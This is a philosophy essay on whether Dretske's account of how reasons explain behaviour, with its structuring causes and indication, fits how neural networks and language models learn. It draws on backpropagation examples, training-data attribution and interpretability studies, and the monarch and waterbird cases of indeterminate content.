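Dretske's distinction is also supposed to answer the exclusion problem. Jaegwon Kim's *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010, first published in 1991) takes Dretske to start from the thesis that reasons explain behavior by causing it. Kim holds that a phenomenon can have only one complete causal explanation. *The Material Mind* notes that there can be rare exceptions, as when two marksmen's bullets hit someone's heart at the same instant. But it isn't plausible that every action has two independent causes, one mental and one physical.

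Dretske replies that the two explanations explain different things. The physical trigger explains why the rat's paw moved, while the structuring cause explains why C causes that movement, M. For Dretske, the behavior is the process of C's causing M. In *An Argument for a Quasi-Dretskian Approach to Causal Explanation*, Maestrello (2013) weighs this strategy against Kim's principle and concludes that it has flaws but is valuable for explaining certain events.

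Ludwig objects that structuring can be explained physically just as triggering can. This is true of a network, where the final value of a weight is its starting value plus all the changes made during training. We could explain that value with a complete log of the changes, without mentioning F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental causation raises the same difficulty for brains, whose states seem to respond only to one another's local features, even during learning. It suggests that Dretske might reply that the wiring would have been different if conditions outside had been different, but then his view depends on whether that kind of dependence is enough for causal relevance.

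Elsewhere in the argument, Ludwig uses the example of a computer that doesn't sink through a desk because the desk is solid. Electrostatic forces at the surfaces also explain this, but the two explanations don't compete, because the desk's microstructure explains its solidity. The covariance and the log of changes are even more closely related. In the one-weight network, if the bias equals the average target in the sample and all the examples contribute to the first update, the average change in the log is η times the sample covariance.

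On the view of explanation that Geiger and colleagues adopt, the covariance may even explain the link better than the log does. The link still forms if a researcher shuffles the order of the examples, which changes the log, but not if the researcher removes the correlation. This seems to answer Kim's worry about correlation. It doesn't answer the worry about meaning, because on Dretske's own account meaning is not present when the link starts to form.

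### Explaining one particular reply

Critics also object that Dretske answered the wrong question. A learning history might explain why states like C cause outputs like M, but we usually want to know why someone acted just now. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a pupil who raises her hand, the structuring is over by the time she acts, so content seems relevant only to the past. Ludwig imagines someone who has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain this person's actions by citing reasons, even though they have no learning history.

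Carrie Figdor replied in 2003 that Dretske could draw an answer from his own view. He already held that behavior is not identical to bodily movement, because it is a process that includes the movement's internal cause. Figdor argues that treating mental states in a similarly non-reductive way allows their content to play a role each time they cause something. In the Sydney case, the cause of "Canberra" would presumably be a state that has content and depends on the set of activations but is not identical to it.

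It is hard to see how an experiment on a network could support this claim. Changing the activations can change the reply, but if two networks have the same weights and activations and differ only in their history, as with the accidental duplicate, they give the same reply. Someone who accepts Figdor's metaphysics can deny that this comparison tests what content does, but then the argument has to rest on the metaphysics.

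*The Material Mind* gives a separate reason not to infer the cause of a particular event from a general correlation. Two places equally far from a transmitter receive its radio signal at the same moment. If the signal had not reached one, it would not have reached the other, yet neither arrival causes the other. Likewise, a covariance during training doesn't establish that C produced today's reply. Only an experiment on that reply, such as the interchange intervention, can establish that. *Metaphysical worries*, which is sympathetic to Dretske, holds that the trigger and the structuring cause don't compete, because the trigger explains why a movement happens when it does and the structuring cause explains why movements of that kind happen in those circumstances.

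Another difficulty is that beliefs don't have fixed effects. Someone who believes you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or plot against you, depending on their temperament and their other beliefs and desires. Ludwig argues that if learning gave C its content by linking it to M, citing that content won't explain why C later causes something other than M. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admits that he had not extended his account to novel behavior but denies that this is impossible, and refers to the last part of his 1988 book. *Metaphysical worries* still calls the account largely undeveloped on this point.

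Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could recruit a state for a role that depends on what other states are present. Network training offers a partial answer. For a weight from c to any later unit j, the average change is

E[Δw] = −η E[cδ],

where δ is the rate at which the loss rises as the input to unit j rises. Since δ depends on the other activations, training can give C one effect in one setting and a different effect in another, as when a model corrects a false claim on its own but ignores it during a task. However, the correlation that changes the weight is now between c and δ, and it may be unclear which condition in the world, if any, δ depends on.

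### Testing a structuring claim by changing the training data

A claim about a structuring cause implies that a different history would have led to a different result. Researchers can't raise the same rat twice, but they can retrain a network from the same starting weights with some of the data changed. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often try to trace an output back to the training data without retraining.

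*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to do this. A tool called OLMoTrace looks for long stretches of a model's output that also occur in its training data. In one case it traced a Chinese phrase about a woman's reading habits and programming classes to the data from the model's later training. A match shows that the text was there, but not that it made a difference. Influence functions address that second point, by estimating how a model's predictions would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The usual formula is

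I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z is the training example, z′ is the output to explain, ∇L lists how fast the loss on each changes with every weight, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Roughly, the score is high when learning from z also makes z′ more likely. In the one-weight network, the corresponding quantity for a single example is (t − b)c, its own contribution to the covariance.

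The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. This rarely happens with large networks, so two groups have checked influence scores by retraining.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how training produces induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Here F is the fact that B followed A earlier, and M is the higher probability of B. They calculated which training samples most influenced such heads in four small models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then repeated the part of training in which the heads form, either removing or duplicating up to 10% of the samples. Removing the most influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random samples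 had almost no effect.

The influential samples, which included XML, LaTeX and even strings of nonsense, were full of repetition, as one would expect if the heads form because earlier repetitions predict the next token. Chen and colleagues also wrote artificial samples with the same kinds of pattern, which raised the smallest model's induction score from 0.432 to 0.485. The repetition seems to matter more than the subject of the text.

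Their results also bear on Hofmann and Schulte's last step. Influential samples from much earlier or later in training could replace those from the period when the heads form. The heads still strengthened when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in that period, and the models with added or removed samples eventually reached similar scores. So particular co-occurrences affected when the heads formed but were largely interchangeable. The heads form because of a regularity throughout the whole body of text, which is closer to a fact about information than to a list of coincidences.

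Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on a full body of text and one on the same text without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. One pattern involved words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. With 5.6 billion tokens of training text, the model trained on the full text preferred the correct sentence in 86% of test sentence pairs. Removing the sentences with this pattern lowered that figure by 32 percentage points, almost to the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the model's preference came from the removed sentences.

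Sindlinger and colleagues tested a model trained on Wikipedia on 3,221 facts whose two main terms, such as Paris and France, occurred together at least ten times. The model got 20.5% of them right. For those facts, the researchers removed the training sentences that contained both terms, along with sentences that contained only one if that term was not too common. A model trained on the remaining text was only 3.2 percentage points less accurate. It got 261 of the original model's correct answers wrong, but it also got some other facts right that the original had missed, partly because removing mentions of a name makes it less likely to appear as a wrong answer. For example, with fewer mentions of Warsaw, the model can correctly give Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

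For facts that did depend on the removed sentences, the team checked the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores for each fact. Of these, 66% mentioned only one of the two terms and 19% mentioned both. Sentences with one term are far more common, so this doesn't show that they matter more individually. But it means that a high influence score for a sentence about Canberra would be weak evidence that the model learned from it that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

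Neither experiment isolates recruitment as Dretske describes it. Removing sentences from the training text can change both how well an internal state detects F and what that state causes. In a stricter test, researchers would keep the detector fixed, break the correlation between F and the correct output, and check whether the link from C to M still formed.

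## Connecting existing indicators or building new ones

Before training begins, Dretske's rat already has a state C that indicates the light, and the food only gives C a new effect. Similarly, unit c in the one-weight network already tracks F before training, and training changes only the weight on c.

Most networks start with random weights and no unit that already indicates F. Training changes the weights leading into a unit, which determine what it responds to, as well as the weights leading out of it. So training can build C as well as connect it to M, which makes it less clear that C's indicating F explains why C causes M.

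### How training changes what a unit detects

Backpropagation, the standard method of working out these changes, applies the chain rule of calculus backward from the loss. The smallest network that shows it has two inputs, one hidden unit c and one output y:

c = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂,  y = wc.

Let the loss again be ½(t − y)². The outgoing weight w affects the loss by changing y, so ∂L/∂w = −(t − y)c. An incoming weight affects the loss by changing c, which changes y, and the chain rule multiplies the rates along the way:

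∂L/∂v₁ = (∂L/∂y)(∂y/∂c)(∂c/∂v₁) = −(t − y) · w · x₁.

Gradient descent therefore makes the changes

Δw = η(t − y)c,  Δv₁ = η(t − y)wx₁.

Because of the w in the second formula, the change in what a unit detects depends on the effect the unit already has. If w is 0, the incoming weights don't change on that step.

Suppose F holds half the time, and t is +1 when F holds and −1 when it doesn't. The input x₁ is also +1 or −1 and matches t in 90% of cases, so E[x₁t] = 0.8. The input x₂ is unrelated to F. Let w and v₂ start at 0.1 and v₁ at 0. The hidden unit initially depends only on x₂, so it carries no information about F.

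On the first step, v₁ rises by 0.08η on average, while w falls by 0.001η. The unit has begun to respond to F, but its link to the output hasn't grown. With η at 0.1, w starts to rise on the second step, when c correlates weakly with F. After twelve steps, v₁ has overtaken v₂, so c is positive in 90% of F cases, and w is about 0.14. Eventually v₂ decays toward zero, and v₁ and w both settle at about 0.89.

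If w had started at −0.1, v₁ would have gone down and the unit would have become a detector of F's absence. The unit's eventual indication thus depended on the sign of an arbitrary link it already had. On the first step, this reverses the order of explanation in Dretske's account, where C's correlation with F explains its link to M.

### The priority problem

If C came to indicate F only because doing so reduced the loss, there was no earlier indication of F to explain why C causes M. This problem goes further than Ludwig's complaint that C acquires its function too late to explain why C causes M. Ludwig accepted that C's earlier indication of F could explain it, but when training has built C from scratch, there may have been no earlier indication. The panda pattern that Butlin counted as meeting Dretske's conditions is an example, since AlexNet had no panda detector before it was trained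 on labelled pictures.

Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, describes a similar case. NETtalk, a network from 1987, learned to turn English text into phonemes, the sounds of speech. Training led its hidden layer to group vowels separately from consonants, although the error signal concerned only the phonemes in the output. Shea points out that every hidden unit carried some correlational information about many things from the start, and that training built the new groupings from this information.

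Jerry Fodor argued that learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it, so the learner must already be able to represent whatever it learns. Shea replies that psychology can explain how a representation develops without citing any earlier contents. This is a helpful reply to Fodor, but Dretske needs C itself to have indicated F, which takes more than earlier correlations of some kind.

One could instead locate the recruitment a layer earlier, at the inputs. In the two-input network, x₁ indicated F all along, and training connected it to the output through c. That restores Dretske's order, but it gives the content to x₁, not c. It also works badly for realistic inputs. Shea mentions a color-classifying network with 96 inputs, each one binary digit in a measurement of reflected light. A single digit makes sense only as part of its number, and similarly, no single pixel indicates a panda.

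A better reply is that training proceeds in small steps, and partial indication at one step explains a stronger link at the next. The final value of w is its starting value plus all the changes made during training, and w grows only on steps when c already correlates with the remaining error. In the example, almost all of the growth from 0.1 to 0.89 happens after c has started to track F.

The reverse is also true, because a stronger link speeds up the change in v₁. Both wΔw and v₁Δv₁ + v₂Δv₂ equal η(t − y)wc, so when the steps are very small, w² and v₁² + v₂² rise by the same amount, and the detector and the link grow together. Two things can explain each other in this way, just as a path across a field stays clear because people walk on it, and people walk on it because it is clear. But then C's indicating F is only half of the explanation, and the other half is that C causes M.

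Dretske would also have to accept degrees of indication. On Ludwig's reading of him, C indicates F only when the probability of F given C is 1, so c never indicates F in this network. If x₁ always matched t, c would meet that standard after about ten steps, when w had risen only from 0.1 to about 0.15 on its way to 1, and strict indication could then explain most of the link's strength. But few detectors in a real network are likely to be perfect. The first update also remains a difficulty, though a smaller one in a large network, because among thousands of units with random weights, some will correlate slightly with F. That correlation depends on their weights and not on a lucky sample, so it would show up again in fresh data.

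A weaker proposal is that C has content if its indicating F keeps the link between C and M in place, however the link arose. Suppose the network has settled and training continues, but x₁ is no longer correlated with t. The average change in w is then −ηw(v₁² + v₂²), and both w and v₁ shrink toward 0, so the correlation was maintaining the link. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed even if the correlation disappears, so the proposal has to be that the correlation kept the link in place while training lasted. A built indicator can have content on that condition, but the condition explains only why C still caused M when training ended, not why this unit rather than another came to cause M.

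Dretske's earlier theory handles built indicators more easily. In Dretske's 1983 summary, a structure's content is the kind of information it was "developed to carry", and a structure can develop to carry information that it didn't carry at first. Shea's preferred theory, infotel semantics, similarly picks out, from all the correlations a state has, the one that explains how the system came to be trained to behave as it does. Both theories determine what a built indicator represents, but neither meets Dretske's later aim, which was for the indication to come first and explain the behavior. The small-steps reply meets part of that aim, which seems to be as much as is possible for a network that builds its own detectors.

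Animals build detectors as well. Shea cites John Morton and Mark Johnson's theory of face recognition, in which infants half an hour old prefer to look at moving, face-like patterns. This preference gives a second system faces to learn from, and the infant eventually recognizes a particular person, John. At birth, something in the infant's visual signal correlates with John's presence, but no state represents him. The rat avoids the priority problem only because the experimenter chose a stimulus it could already detect.

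### Features that stay fixed and features that form

How far a network builds its detectors depends partly on its size and starting weights. Suppose a layer has 10,000 hidden units, with activations of about 1 in size and outgoing weights of about 0.01. After one step on a single example, the changes to the outgoing weights move the output by η(t − y) times the sum of the squared activations, and that sum is about 10,000. For each input of size 1, the changes to the incoming weights move the output by η(t − y) times the sum of the squared outgoing weights, and that sum is only about 1.

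So nearly all the learning consists of new links from units that still respond as they did before. Theorists call training "lazy" when a network's features stay this close to where they started. This is very close to Dretske's picture, except that thousands of weak indicators produce the output together, rather than a single C. An engineer can get the same result by freezing the lower layers and training only the output weights. In the one-unit network, however, w and v₂ both started at 0.1, so the two sums are similar in size and the feature changes along with the link.

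Pretraining changes a language model's features. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed three models with about a billion parameters each as they learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. They used a crosscoder, which describes a model's activations at several saved stages of training with one shared list of features, so they could compare a feature across stages. For each stage, they estimated how much removing a feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb.

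One of the models, Pythia-1B, chose the right verb about half the time after 128 million tokens of training and more than 90% of the time after 4 billion. At 1 billion tokens, its influential features included one that responded to the letters "-ans" in words like "vans" and another for the word "woman". By 4 billion, it had a feature for plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", became important between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy hardly changed. BLOOM, a multilingual model, went from separate features for particular languages to features shared by several languages.

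A feature for "-ans" is a crude indicator of a plural subject, and a feature for plural nouns is a better one. The change from the first to the second resembles the gradual improvement that the small-steps reply describes, but the crosscoder lists them as separate features, so the later one may have replaced the earlier one without developing from it. Another feature, for "man", had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Training may have removed this feature and rebuilt it, or the feature may have remained without influencing the verb until later training put it back to use. The effect scores don't distinguish these possibilities, because they depend both on what a feature responds to and on what it is connected to.

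Bayazit and colleagues also warn that their feature labels are partly subjective, that their estimates of each feature's effect rely on gradients, and that features from the earliest stages of training are especially hard to interpret. So a model that seems to have no indicator of F early in training may have one that researchers haven't recognized.

### What later training finds already there

A pretrained model already has many features before later training begins, much as the rat already had indicators before it learned. This is true whether or not pretraining gives those features content.

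The closest match to recruitment so far comes from Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. The fine-tuned model often backtracks, writing something like "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward and colleagues ran both models on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracks, then subtracted the model's overall average to get a direction in its activations.

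Adding the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model's activations made the fine-tuned model backtrack much more. The base model never backtracked, even with either direction added to its own activations. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 would mean they were the same. It appears that the base model already had a feature that didn't cause backtracking, and that fine-tuning made it do so. The base model's direction doesn't work simply by making the word "wait" more likely, since it has no strong connection to that word.

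We don't yet know F, the condition that the direction indicates. The direction is active in many places where the model does not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction represents something more abstract and is one of several triggers for backtracking. A mistake in the reasoning would be a natural candidate for F, but until someone identifies F, we can't tell whether fine-tuning connected the direction to backtracking because of what it indicates.

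What fine-tuning can easily connect also depends on which conditions pretraining has separated. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks trained on two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. Some trained on both tasks in equal proportion throughout, and those that learned both well handled them through a single pathway. Others trained mostly on one task at first and developed partly separate pathways. When the networks were then fine-tuned to refuse one task, those with a single pathway at first refused the other task too, while those with separate pathways mostly did not. In both groups, refusal ran through the components that had been most important for copying.

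Bruijns and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning co-opts existing circuitry. In Dretske's terms, a network that doesn't yet have separate states for two conditions has to build them before it can link an output to just one of the conditions.

### Reward compared with imitation

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's skill its base model already has. They studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models had learned through reward-driven training, four through distillation (imitating another model's written reasoning), and one, QwQ-32B, through both.

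For each pair, they sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 categories on the basis of its activations. The categories are meant to capture kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category they then looked for a vector that would push the base model toward what the reasoning model would write. Finally, they let the base model solve problems while the reasoning model read along. Wherever the two models would have chosen different tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the program added the matching vector to the base model's activations. The measure of success was

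recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning score − base score).

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% and its reward-trained descendant 95.8%. The hybrid scored 81.8%, a recovery of about 60%. With a distilled descendant of the same base model, which scored 97.5%, the hybrid reached only 66.4%, a recovery of about 15%. Over three sets of problems, recovery averaged about 76% for the reward-trained models, against a reported 11% for distillation. (The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%, and the figure comes to 11% only with QwQ-32B included.)

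In the reward-trained pairs, the vectors acted on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the vectors with random directions in two of these pairs, the hybrids did worse than the base models. They infer that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also changes the kinds of reasoning themselves.

The low recovery figure for distillation is weak evidence that the base models lacked something. Recovery was around zero for one distilled pair, the same pair in which Ward and colleagues found the backtracking direction. So at least one relevant feature was present in a base model that the method could hardly improve. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could reflect the limits of their search for vectors.

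The evidence for high recovery is also narrow, since all four reward-trained models belong to one family, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all the test problems are mathematical. On the two harder sets, recovery for the family's two larger models was only 49% to 60%. More importantly for Dretske, the vectors correspond to M, not C. Each vector provides a way to produce a kind of reasoning step, which is like the rat's ability to press a bar before it learned to do so when the light was on. An indicator is needed to determine when to take a step, and the hybrid gets this timing entirely from the reasoning model. A recovery of 76% is therefore compatible with reward having either connected existing indicators to these steps or built new ones.

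One reason to expect reward to favor outputs the model can already produce is that training can only reward an output that occurs. In distillation, by contrast, the loss measures the probability the learner assigns to the other model's token, even if the learner would almost never have chosen that token. Distillation can therefore push the learner toward quite unfamiliar outputs.

But this restriction applies to outputs, not indicators. Suppose the bar-pressing network has the hidden unit c, whose incoming weights can change. While the network presses about half the time, the average change in v₁ under the same policy-gradient rule is about 0.25ηwE[rx₁], where r is the reward for a press. This expression has the same form as the earlier one, so reward can also build a detector for the condition under which pressing is rewarded.

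### Whether reward creates new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reward-driven training gives a language model any new abilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) review both sides in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. Some earlier studies found that trained models solve more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but fewer when both get many attempts at each problem. This suggests that training makes a model favor solutions its base model could already find. Other studies found clear gains even with many attempts.

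Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding a model can give it new abilities by making its existing ones more reliable. If a problem takes N steps and the model gets each step right independently with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability p^N. With five steps, raising p from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the chance of success from about 0.0024 to 0.168. To test this, they trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, one of them based on the Rubik's cube, then tested them on problems of two to five operations. After training, models could solve some problems that they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. The product of the success rates on single steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximizes the average reward.

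Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.0024 chance of success per attempt has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 91% chance in 1,000. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the training may add no new knowledge. Their result still matters, because a solution that almost never appears is of little use. But on Dretske's account, one would expect this result from strengthening links that already exist.

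Hanna and Corrado (2025) prove a related result in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* In their model, an agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, can select either an action on the world or a "thought action", which earns no reward and only changes the agent's internal state. A standard method of improving the policy will replace an ordinary action with a thought action only if the existing policy would earn more reward from the new internal state, so thinking can lead to better behavior only if that behavior is already available.

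Their example has ten positions in a row, with a reward at the right-hand end. In its bad internal state, the agent walks left, away from the reward; in its good state, it walks right, toward it. After one round of improvement, an agent in the bad state switches to the good state and then walks right. After ten rounds, it walks right from either state without switching. Reward first made use of a disposition the agent already had, then built the same disposition in the state that lacked it. The proof covers an idealized method, not gradient descent in a large network, but it shows that the same reward can have both effects.

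The same process, repeated often enough, could take a model a long way from its base. Once single steps are reliable, longer solutions begin to occur, and training can then reward those. Training can reward only outputs that occur, which limits what a model learns at any one moment but not what it can eventually learn.

Reward-driven training on a pretrained model fits Dretske's picture better than the other stages of training do. The model already has a stock of indicators and has to produce the output itself, and the reward depends on whether F holds. Fine-tuning on examples can also recruit existing features, as the backtracking case suggests, but the model doesn't have to produce the output first. Pretraining fits worst because it builds many of the indicators together with their links. In the Sydney case, the feature for false statements seems to be there by the end of pretraining, and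 later training changes whether the model corrects the user, which is the order Dretske requires. A direct test would track one such feature through reward-driven training, measuring its response to false statements and its effect on the reply at every stage.

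## Which of several correlated conditions a state represents

Even if training connects a feature to a correction because of what the feature indicates, it may indicate several things, such as a statement's falsity and its oddness. Dretske knew that indicators normally indicate many things, and he relied on an indicator's function to determine which of them it represents. Stich doubts that function can do this, starting with Dretske's own example of a rat.

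The rat's state C indicates that the light is on. It also indicates that the experimenter has closed the first switch, that the second switch has connected the bar to the food dispenser, that the experimenter is in the lab, that the city's power grid is working, and that pressing the bar will produce a piece of Rat Chow, or simply food. Stich is willing to rule out the power grid, but has no idea how to choose among several of the others.

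The problem also arises outside laboratories. In another of Stich's examples, a dog called Fido has a master, Clyde, who is usually kind but beats him when drunk. When Clyde is drunk, he fumbles with the door lock, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears this. Fido's state indicates a certain sound, but also that Clyde is fumbling with the lock, that he is drunk, that he is in a nasty mood, and that Fido will get a beating unless he hides.

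In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga distinguishes two sources of this indeterminacy. Some candidates are different links in one causal chain, as when drink makes Fido's master, Clyde, fumble and the fumbling makes a sound. Others are different properties of the same thing, as when a pellet is both Rat Chow and food. In either case, which candidate the state represents affects what counts as an error. When Clyde is sober but fumbles because his hands are cold, Fido's state is correct if it represents the sound but false if it represents a drunken master.

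### Strict and weak indication

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2021) argues that Dretske can't both give states definite contents and leave enough room for error. The argument starts from an ambiguity in "indicates" that Godfrey-Smith (1992) discussed in *Indication and adaptation*.

On the strict reading, C indicates F only if P(F|C) = 1 while the animal is learning. C then represents whatever it perfectly correlated with during learning, and can misrepresent only later, in different surroundings. Buckner objects that correlations during learning are rarely perfect. Animals make mistakes during training, they often settle for a good enough signal, and their surroundings are noisy and sometimes deceptive. People also keep improving their skills for decades, so there may be no moment when learning ends and error becomes possible.

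On the weak reading, P(F|C) can be less than 1, so C can occur in error even during learning. But then too many conditions qualify as what C represents. Buckner imagines a bird with a state that controls its pecking and correlates to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks. Reinforcement depends only on how well each condition correlates with reward, and they all do to some extent. Dretske recognized in 1988 that the disjunction problem returns if a state has no definite function.

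The strict reading is less definite than Buckner suggests. As Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the probability of "F or G" given C is at least as high as the probability of F given C. So if F is certain given C, "F or G" is too, for any G. Requiring a perfect correlation therefore excludes conditions that are sometimes absent when C occurs, but not broader conditions such as "F or G".

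### A hundred butterflies

Stich takes another example from Dretske. Monarch butterflies taste foul because of the plants they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. In the example, viceroys are harmless but benefit from looking like monarchs.

Suppose that while a bird is learning, it meets 95 monarchs, 5 viceroys, and 100 harmless butterflies that look quite different from both. Its state C occurs whenever it meets a monarch or a viceroy, and at no other time. For the weak reading, let the threshold be 0.9.

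| Candidate for F | P(F given C) | Strict reading | Weak reading | The 5 viceroys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 0.95 | Excluded | Allowed | Errors |
| Foul-tasting butterfly | 0.95 | Excluded | Allowed | Errors |
| Monarch or viceroy | 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Correct |
| Butterfly with monarch-like wings | 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Correct |

On the strict reading, the bird makes no errors about the viceroys, although it misses five good meals. On the weak reading, it makes either five errors or none, depending on which content we choose, and the definition gives us no basis for choosing.

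The learning rule doesn't choose either. Let the target t be 1 for a foul-tasting butterfly and 0 for any other. In the one-weight network, with the bias at the average target, the first change to C's weight is proportional to

Cov(c, t) = 0.475 − 0.5 × 0.475 = 0.2375.

A state that occurred only at monarchs would have a covariance of about 0.249, so a state that confuses the two species gains control almost as quickly as one that doesn't. The covariance of 0.2375 is the same whether we call C a monarch detector that made five mistakes or a monarch-or-viceroy detector that made none.

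Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, proves a similar result for natural selection, using a creature that grabs orange round things, most of which are peaches. For the butterflies, suppose that avoiding a monarch earns 1 point and avoiding a viceroy loses 0.2 points. If we treat C as a monarch detector, its 95 hits earn 95 points and its 5 false alarms lose 1, for a total of 94. If we treat it as a monarch-or-viceroy detector, it has 100 hits worth an average of 0.94 points each and no false alarms, so the total is again 94. Martínez notes that in 1988 Dretske looked to learning to reduce this indeterminacy, but the two totals are equal whether the points stand for offspring or for reward.

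Stich adds that indication itself can be vague. A species of bird might live across a region where monarchs and viceroys are both common at one end, but viceroys become steadily rarer towards the other end, where there are only monarchs. There seems to be no principled place at which C stops indicating "monarch or viceroy" and starts indicating "monarch".

### A classifier that uses the background

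Image classifiers have a similar problem when each kind of animal in their training pictures usually appears against the same kind of background. Researchers study this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. If there were equal numbers of each kind of bird, 95% of the water scenes would contain waterbirds, the same proportion as with the butterflies.

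Let C be a state that raises the probability of the label "waterbird". A unit that responded only to water would have a covariance of 0.225 with the correct label, compared with 0.25 for a perfect waterbird detector, so training could easily link either one to the label. But unlike a butterfly and its wings, a bird and its background are separate parts of a picture, so researchers can change one without the other. *Inference Dynamics* describes a test that replaces each background with one of the opposite kind and leaves the bird's pixels unchanged.

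*Attention IoU* (2025) instead varied the training set. As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%. Maps of which parts of the picture most affected the answer also shifted from the bird toward the background. Because the study varied the correlation in the training data, these results are good evidence that the correlation caused the classifiers to rely on the background.

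*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested a trained model on the bird and the background separately. With only the background visible, the model was right 91% and 97% of the time for the two combinations in which the background suited the bird, but only 30% and 35% for the other two. With only the bird visible, its average accuracy hardly changed, and its accuracy on the worst combination rose from 71% to 78%. The model evidently used both bird and background, although the masks came from its own processing and may not have separated the two cleanly.

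None of these tests identifies the internal state responsible. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looked for such states in seven categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Earlier work had found that models judged these categories partly by something that tends to accompany the object. For each category, the researchers traced the features behind the model's answer on a single picture and identified the one that tracked the accompanying property. They then ablated that feature (set it to zero) and tested the model on pictures that showed the accompanying property without the object, and on pictures of the object. Ablation made the model rely much less on the accompanying property, with little loss of overall accuracy, which indicates that the feature had been helping to produce the object's name while tracking the accompanying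 property.

On the strict reading, a feature that responds to water and is active for 95 pictures of waterbirds and 5 of landbirds represents water, and it is correct about all 100 pictures. On the weak reading, it could equally well represent waterbirds and be wrong about the 5 pictures of landbirds. If every training picture of water contained a waterbird, even the strict reading would allow the feature to represent either water or waterbirds.

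*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer 2026) describes a practical remedy for that last case. The method uses a second network to separate each object from its background and fill in the hole, then adds new combinations of objects and backgrounds to the training data. This reduces a classifier's reliance on backgrounds even when no original picture breaks the correlation. The classifier now has a training history in which the two conditions sometimes occur separately, which Dretske's theory requires for a state to represent one rather than the other.

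### Dretske's replies

Dretske replied to Stich in the same 1990 symposium by choosing the strict reading. He held that perfect reliability is the only principled standard, so the bird has a monarch indicator only where it could not mistake a viceroy for a monarch. He conceded that he had no principled way to say when the chance of an exception is small enough to ignore, but thought that many areas of philosophy faced the same problem. On this view, the bird with 95 monarchs and 5 viceroys has no state that represents monarchs. If "perfect" is taken literally, the same is true of a bird whose learning period included a single viceroy blown in by the wind.

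In an earlier paper (1986), Dretske appealed to the way animals learn new cues. A bird that first recognizes monarchs by their wings might later learn to recognize them by their flight or smell. No fixed list of cues is correlated with C throughout the bird's life, but monarchs are, so C means "monarch". In *Naturalizing Semantics*, Slater (1990) argues that this appeal to learning doesn't show how misrepresentation is possible. It may well explain why C represents a butterfly and not a pattern of light on the retina, but if viceroys set off C throughout the bird's life, "monarch or viceroy" is correlated with C as constantly as "monarch" is. The appeal to learning also helps little with a classifier whose weights no longer change, because its list of cues is fixed.

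### Looking at what explains success

Shea holds that a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains the system's success. His main example is a frog with a cell that fires when a fly passes and makes the frog's tongue dart to the right place. The cell also fires at other little black things. Fodor argued that if flies and little black things had always coincided in the frog's past, natural selection could not determine which of them the cell represents. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and black.

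Shea also requires the explanation to be direct, or "unmediated". The cell correlates with a pattern of light on the frog's retina, perhaps more closely than it does with flies. But that correlation explains how the frog catches flies only because the pattern correlates with flies. For Shea, then, a state doesn't always represent the condition it correlates with most strongly, and the frog can represent flies without being able to tell them from other black specks.

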